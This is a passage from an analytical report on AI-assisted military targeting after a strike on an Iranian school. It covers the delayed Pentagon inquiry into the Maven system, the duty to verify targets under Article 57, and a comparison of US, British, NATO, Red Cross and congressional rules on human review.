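The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that a military command had held the inquiry for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard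 review of the intelligence. In September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. If both accounts are correct, the report may contain little about the intelligence failure at the centre of the case. Central Command commissioned the inquiry and was reviewing its findings, although its own staff's reliance on Maven was one of the issues in question.

Hegseth said in the summer that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". It had not come out by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, is among those pressing for an answer. He told AP that Congress had not received enough information and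 that he expected a full report.

Leaks and outside research revealed the analyst's missed note, the old database, the reduced staff and the trust in Maven. The US government has neither publicly explained the decision nor accepted responsibility for it. In March, the same month it was examining Maven's part in the strike, it gave the system a permanent place in the defence budget process. Brian Hudson argues in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave harm to civilians, so the government was not obliged to act differently.

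## What law and military rules require of the person who approves

The people in charge of a strike have a legal duty to check the target first, and signing the approval does not fulfil that duty by itself. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state, and the US accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

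The colonel in the bakery case clearly decided on an attack. The analyst arguably helped to plan one, though some states have read the article more narrowly. Switzerland, for example, at first accepted these duties only for commanders of battalions or larger units, but dropped that reservation in 2005. The colonel need not repeat every check herself, but she needs good reason to believe that someone has done each one.

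When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A captain with a missile approaching his ship may therefore check less than staff who have weeks. Article 57 obliges planners to use whatever checks they can, but it does not guarantee the reviewer a minimum time, a second source, training or a record.

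Article 52 also requires attackers to presume that a school, home or place of worship is civilian if they doubt whether it is serving a military purpose. At Minab, this rule could have helped only if someone had doubted that the building was a military site, and the database listed it as one.

### Feasible checks at the software's pace

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief about the war with Iran. He said the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That is about one target every three minutes. A commander might argue that a ten-minute check is not feasible at that pace.

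The argument may be sound for a fleeting target, but it is much weaker for a planned one, because the commander chose the starting date and the number of targets. Article 57 covers planning, so it covers that choice too. A commander could reply that the law allows for military considerations, and that hitting many targets at once has military value because it can destroy air defences before they respond. That would justify haste for the relay centre in "Country X", which is part of an air defence network, but not for every storeroom on the list. How far a self-imposed schedule can excuse a missed check is disputed.

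Better software can also make the duty stricter. If a program can compare a target record with a public map in two seconds, a commander who has that program can hardly call the comparison infeasible. The ICRC adds that planners must assess information from all available sources, so a single output is unlikely to be enough to decide that an object is a lawful target. It also notes that a 2016 US Army guide recommends "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, to reduce civilian casualties.

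An older case shows that few legal consequences may follow when the check fails. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had the wrong location for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases did not show the embassy at its current address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. But it advised against holding the aircrew responsible or pursuing senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. A duty to build a good system is hard to enforce against anyone in particular when several agencies share it.

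### The American rules

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People who authorise, direct or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under the directive, operators should also have training, a display they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. A new autonomous weapon that lacks these should fail its review, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

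Under the directive, the pilot who releases a guided missile is entitled to a display he can understand, but the analyst who nominated the target is not, because the directive mostly does not cover decision-support software.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgement has never had a clear definition. The Pentagon has defended this vagueness, arguing that the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable for a policy covering both ship defences and drones, but it leaves an investigator with no standard for judging an eight-second approval. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also warns Congress that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that officials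 can reinterpret or waive such directives.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles are wider in scope and apply to all military AI, including decision support. They require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first principle, responsibility, personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. Under the third, traceability, the relevant people should understand the technology well enough, and its methods and data sources should be open to audit. An analyst could cite traceability when asking for the date of an image. But the principles do not name a responsible post, set a minimum time or provide a penalty.

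The current status of these principles is unclear. The 2023 directive incorporated them for weapons, but the AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The strategy also aims to give staff the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and it lets a board waive requirements that are not in statute. A principle that exists only as policy is therefore weak protection for a reviewer who wants more time.

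The strategy makes individuals accountable for delivery, giving each leading project a single accountable leader and an aggressive timetable. In Skitka's flight simulator, holding students accountable for speed did not help them catch errors. The strategy would be safer if project leaders also had to report how many planted errors their users caught.

### Britain, NATO and the Red Cross

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI, covers decision-support software as well as weapons. It requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The policy behind it requires clear human responsibility for every AI system. It also requires that a system's outputs be "appropriately understood" by the relevant people, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. This is a better starting point than the American directive, because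 it makes a reviewer's understanding a design requirement for a system such as Maven. But that wording is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a senior officer who oversees dozens of projects may know nothing about one night's target list.

British targeting practice also divides the final decision. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local community against the troops. Having two advisers assess different things is more useful than having two people sign the same form. But both advisers usually take the identification of the building as given, so the bakery could pass both checks if it had been misidentified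 as a relay centre.

NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, resemble the American ones. Members agreed that responsibility should clearly rest with humans, that AI should be understandable and traceable, and that people should be able to disengage a system that misbehaves. Each country decides how to apply the principles. When several countries share one installation of Maven, an analyst from one country may act on a label that an analyst from another confirmed, and the principles do not specify which country must keep the record.

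The ICRC is more specific about the reviewer's working conditions. Besides the time and the second source mentioned earlier, it wants users to be able to assess a system's limits in the particular setting and to disregard its output in practice. It suggests that armed forces may need to design and use these systems so that decisions stay at human speed. Armed forces can ignore these recommendations without penalty, but they still matter legally, because a state that could have given reviewers such conditions and chose not to will find it harder to argue that it did everything feasible.

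### What Congress may add

Congress passes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year. Both chambers' versions for 2027 contained clauses on military AI, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

Section 1647 of the Senate version would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", comply with the law and understand the operational context. Staff would be trained in how to question and override outputs. The Arms Control Association lists further requirements, including adequate monitoring data for the people in control and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Section 1653 calls for a clear and accountable human chain of command.

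These provisions would be a real improvement, but the definition suits weapons better than software that recommends targets. Maven does not itself use force, so it is unclear what terminating "the use of force by the system" would mean. The analyst in the bakery case could intervene because he had a veto, but he had no good basis for using it.

The House version has a clearer scope. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises a clause, numbered 1524 in a later text, that would make the Pentagon extend its policy to AI that helps people decide on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the details, including operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this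 would be a "big change". He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

The House would let the Pentagon write most of the requirements itself. The best result would combine the House's scope with the Senate's more detailed safeguards.

Individual senators proposed some stronger measures, which Just Security compares:

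- Adam Schiff's bill would designate an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and require tests with a realistic civilian presence.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review.
- Elissa Slotkin's would let the defence secretary waive a ban on some autonomous weapons only if they made no more errors than trained people.
- Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton's would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it.

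Gillibrand's measure would have missed the high-scoring bakery and quite possibly the school at Minab, where the record may have looked consistent. The measure would work better if it also required the software to flag old records at any confidence level. Slotkin's standard would be demanding if Congress extended it to decision support, since Maven would have failed it on the 2024 figures cited earlier.

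Just Security finds that none of the bills settles how much time and independence a reviewer needs. Few would require anyone to record overreliance on software, as opposed to a technical fault. This omission is serious because Maven may have worked as its makers intended at Minab. Enforcement could also be weak, because the Senate text gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

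Just Security also mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. It is unclear whether the warnings concerned the school or the databases in general. If the reports are right, better information would not have been enough. A rule would also have to block the strike until someone with authority had dealt with the warning and recorded why it was safe to proceed.

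The table compares what the main texts offer the person who approves.

| Text | Who is accountable | Time to check | Information, training and records | If these are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Whatever is feasible | Whatever is feasible | The state may be in breach |
| Directive 3000.09 | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | No minimum | Training and a clear display, for weapons | The weapon may fail review, unless officials waive it |
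| US AI principles, 2020 | Personnel in general | No minimum | Understanding of the technology, and auditable methods | No stated penalty |
| JSP 936 | A senior officer in each organisation, and those who use the system | No fixed minimum | Understanding built into the design | Officials can withhold approval |
| NATO principles | Left to members | No minimum | Understandable and traceable AI | No stated penalty |
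| Red Cross recommendations | Individuals who decide, and their superiors | Enough to deliberate | A second source, and training on the system's limits | Not binding, but the attack may breach the duty to verify |
| Senate clauses | Commanders and operators | No minimum | Monitoring data, training to override, and targeting records | The system may fail review |
| House clause | The Pentagon would decide | The Pentagon would decide | Auditability and training, in a form the Pentagon would decide | The Pentagon would decide |

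### Statements on human control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 discussed the difference between approving a decision and checking it. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. It listed no serving commander or supplier, who might have explained what reviewers see. The commission is a House body that can hold hearings but cannot pass bills, so the warning matters only if the committees that write the defence bill act on it.

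Governments have mostly promised only that a person will be involved. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". In 2024 the two countries had made a narrower written commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

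Such promises have some value, especially for nuclear weapons, where the worst outcome is a launch that nobody chose. They do little for decision support, because a person already approves these strikes, and even the analyst who clicked after eight seconds would satisfy Bessent's version.

### The military case against stricter review

Officers who resist stricter review argue that delay also kills people. In an invented example, an extra two-minute check lets ten more of every 100 missile launchers escape, and each of those kills three friendly soldiers. If the check also prevents two mistaken strikes that would each have killed 11 civilians, it saves 22 people but leads to 30 deaths. Requiring the same check for every target could do harm in some battles.

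The argument is strongest for a war between major powers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be much greater. Hegseth has told senators that AI gives an advantage in targeting cycles and that the US must stay ahead (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Bill Bender, another retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but fears that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

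Bender's concern is a good reason to tie the rules to measured error rates, which Congress could review each year. Deptula's point supports different rules for different targets. Staff can check a relay centre weeks before a war without delaying any strike, and record the date so that nobody has to repeat the check under fire. For a launcher about to fire, an armed force could set the conditions in advance, such as requiring two independent sensors to agree. Summers similarly argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with humans, and to use the same technology to improve oversight.

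The other military objection is that commanders already carry the responsibility. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it.

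That is how accountability should work, and no regulation could have made him more willing to accept it. But accepting responsibility afterwards could not improve the information he had when he made the decision. Ramos thinks a system that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, though he firmly opposes letting machines make the decision. A platoon leader under fire cannot provide such a system, just as the analyst cannot give himself a newer photograph or a lighter shift. Stricter rules would need to name the commanders and officials who can provide these things.
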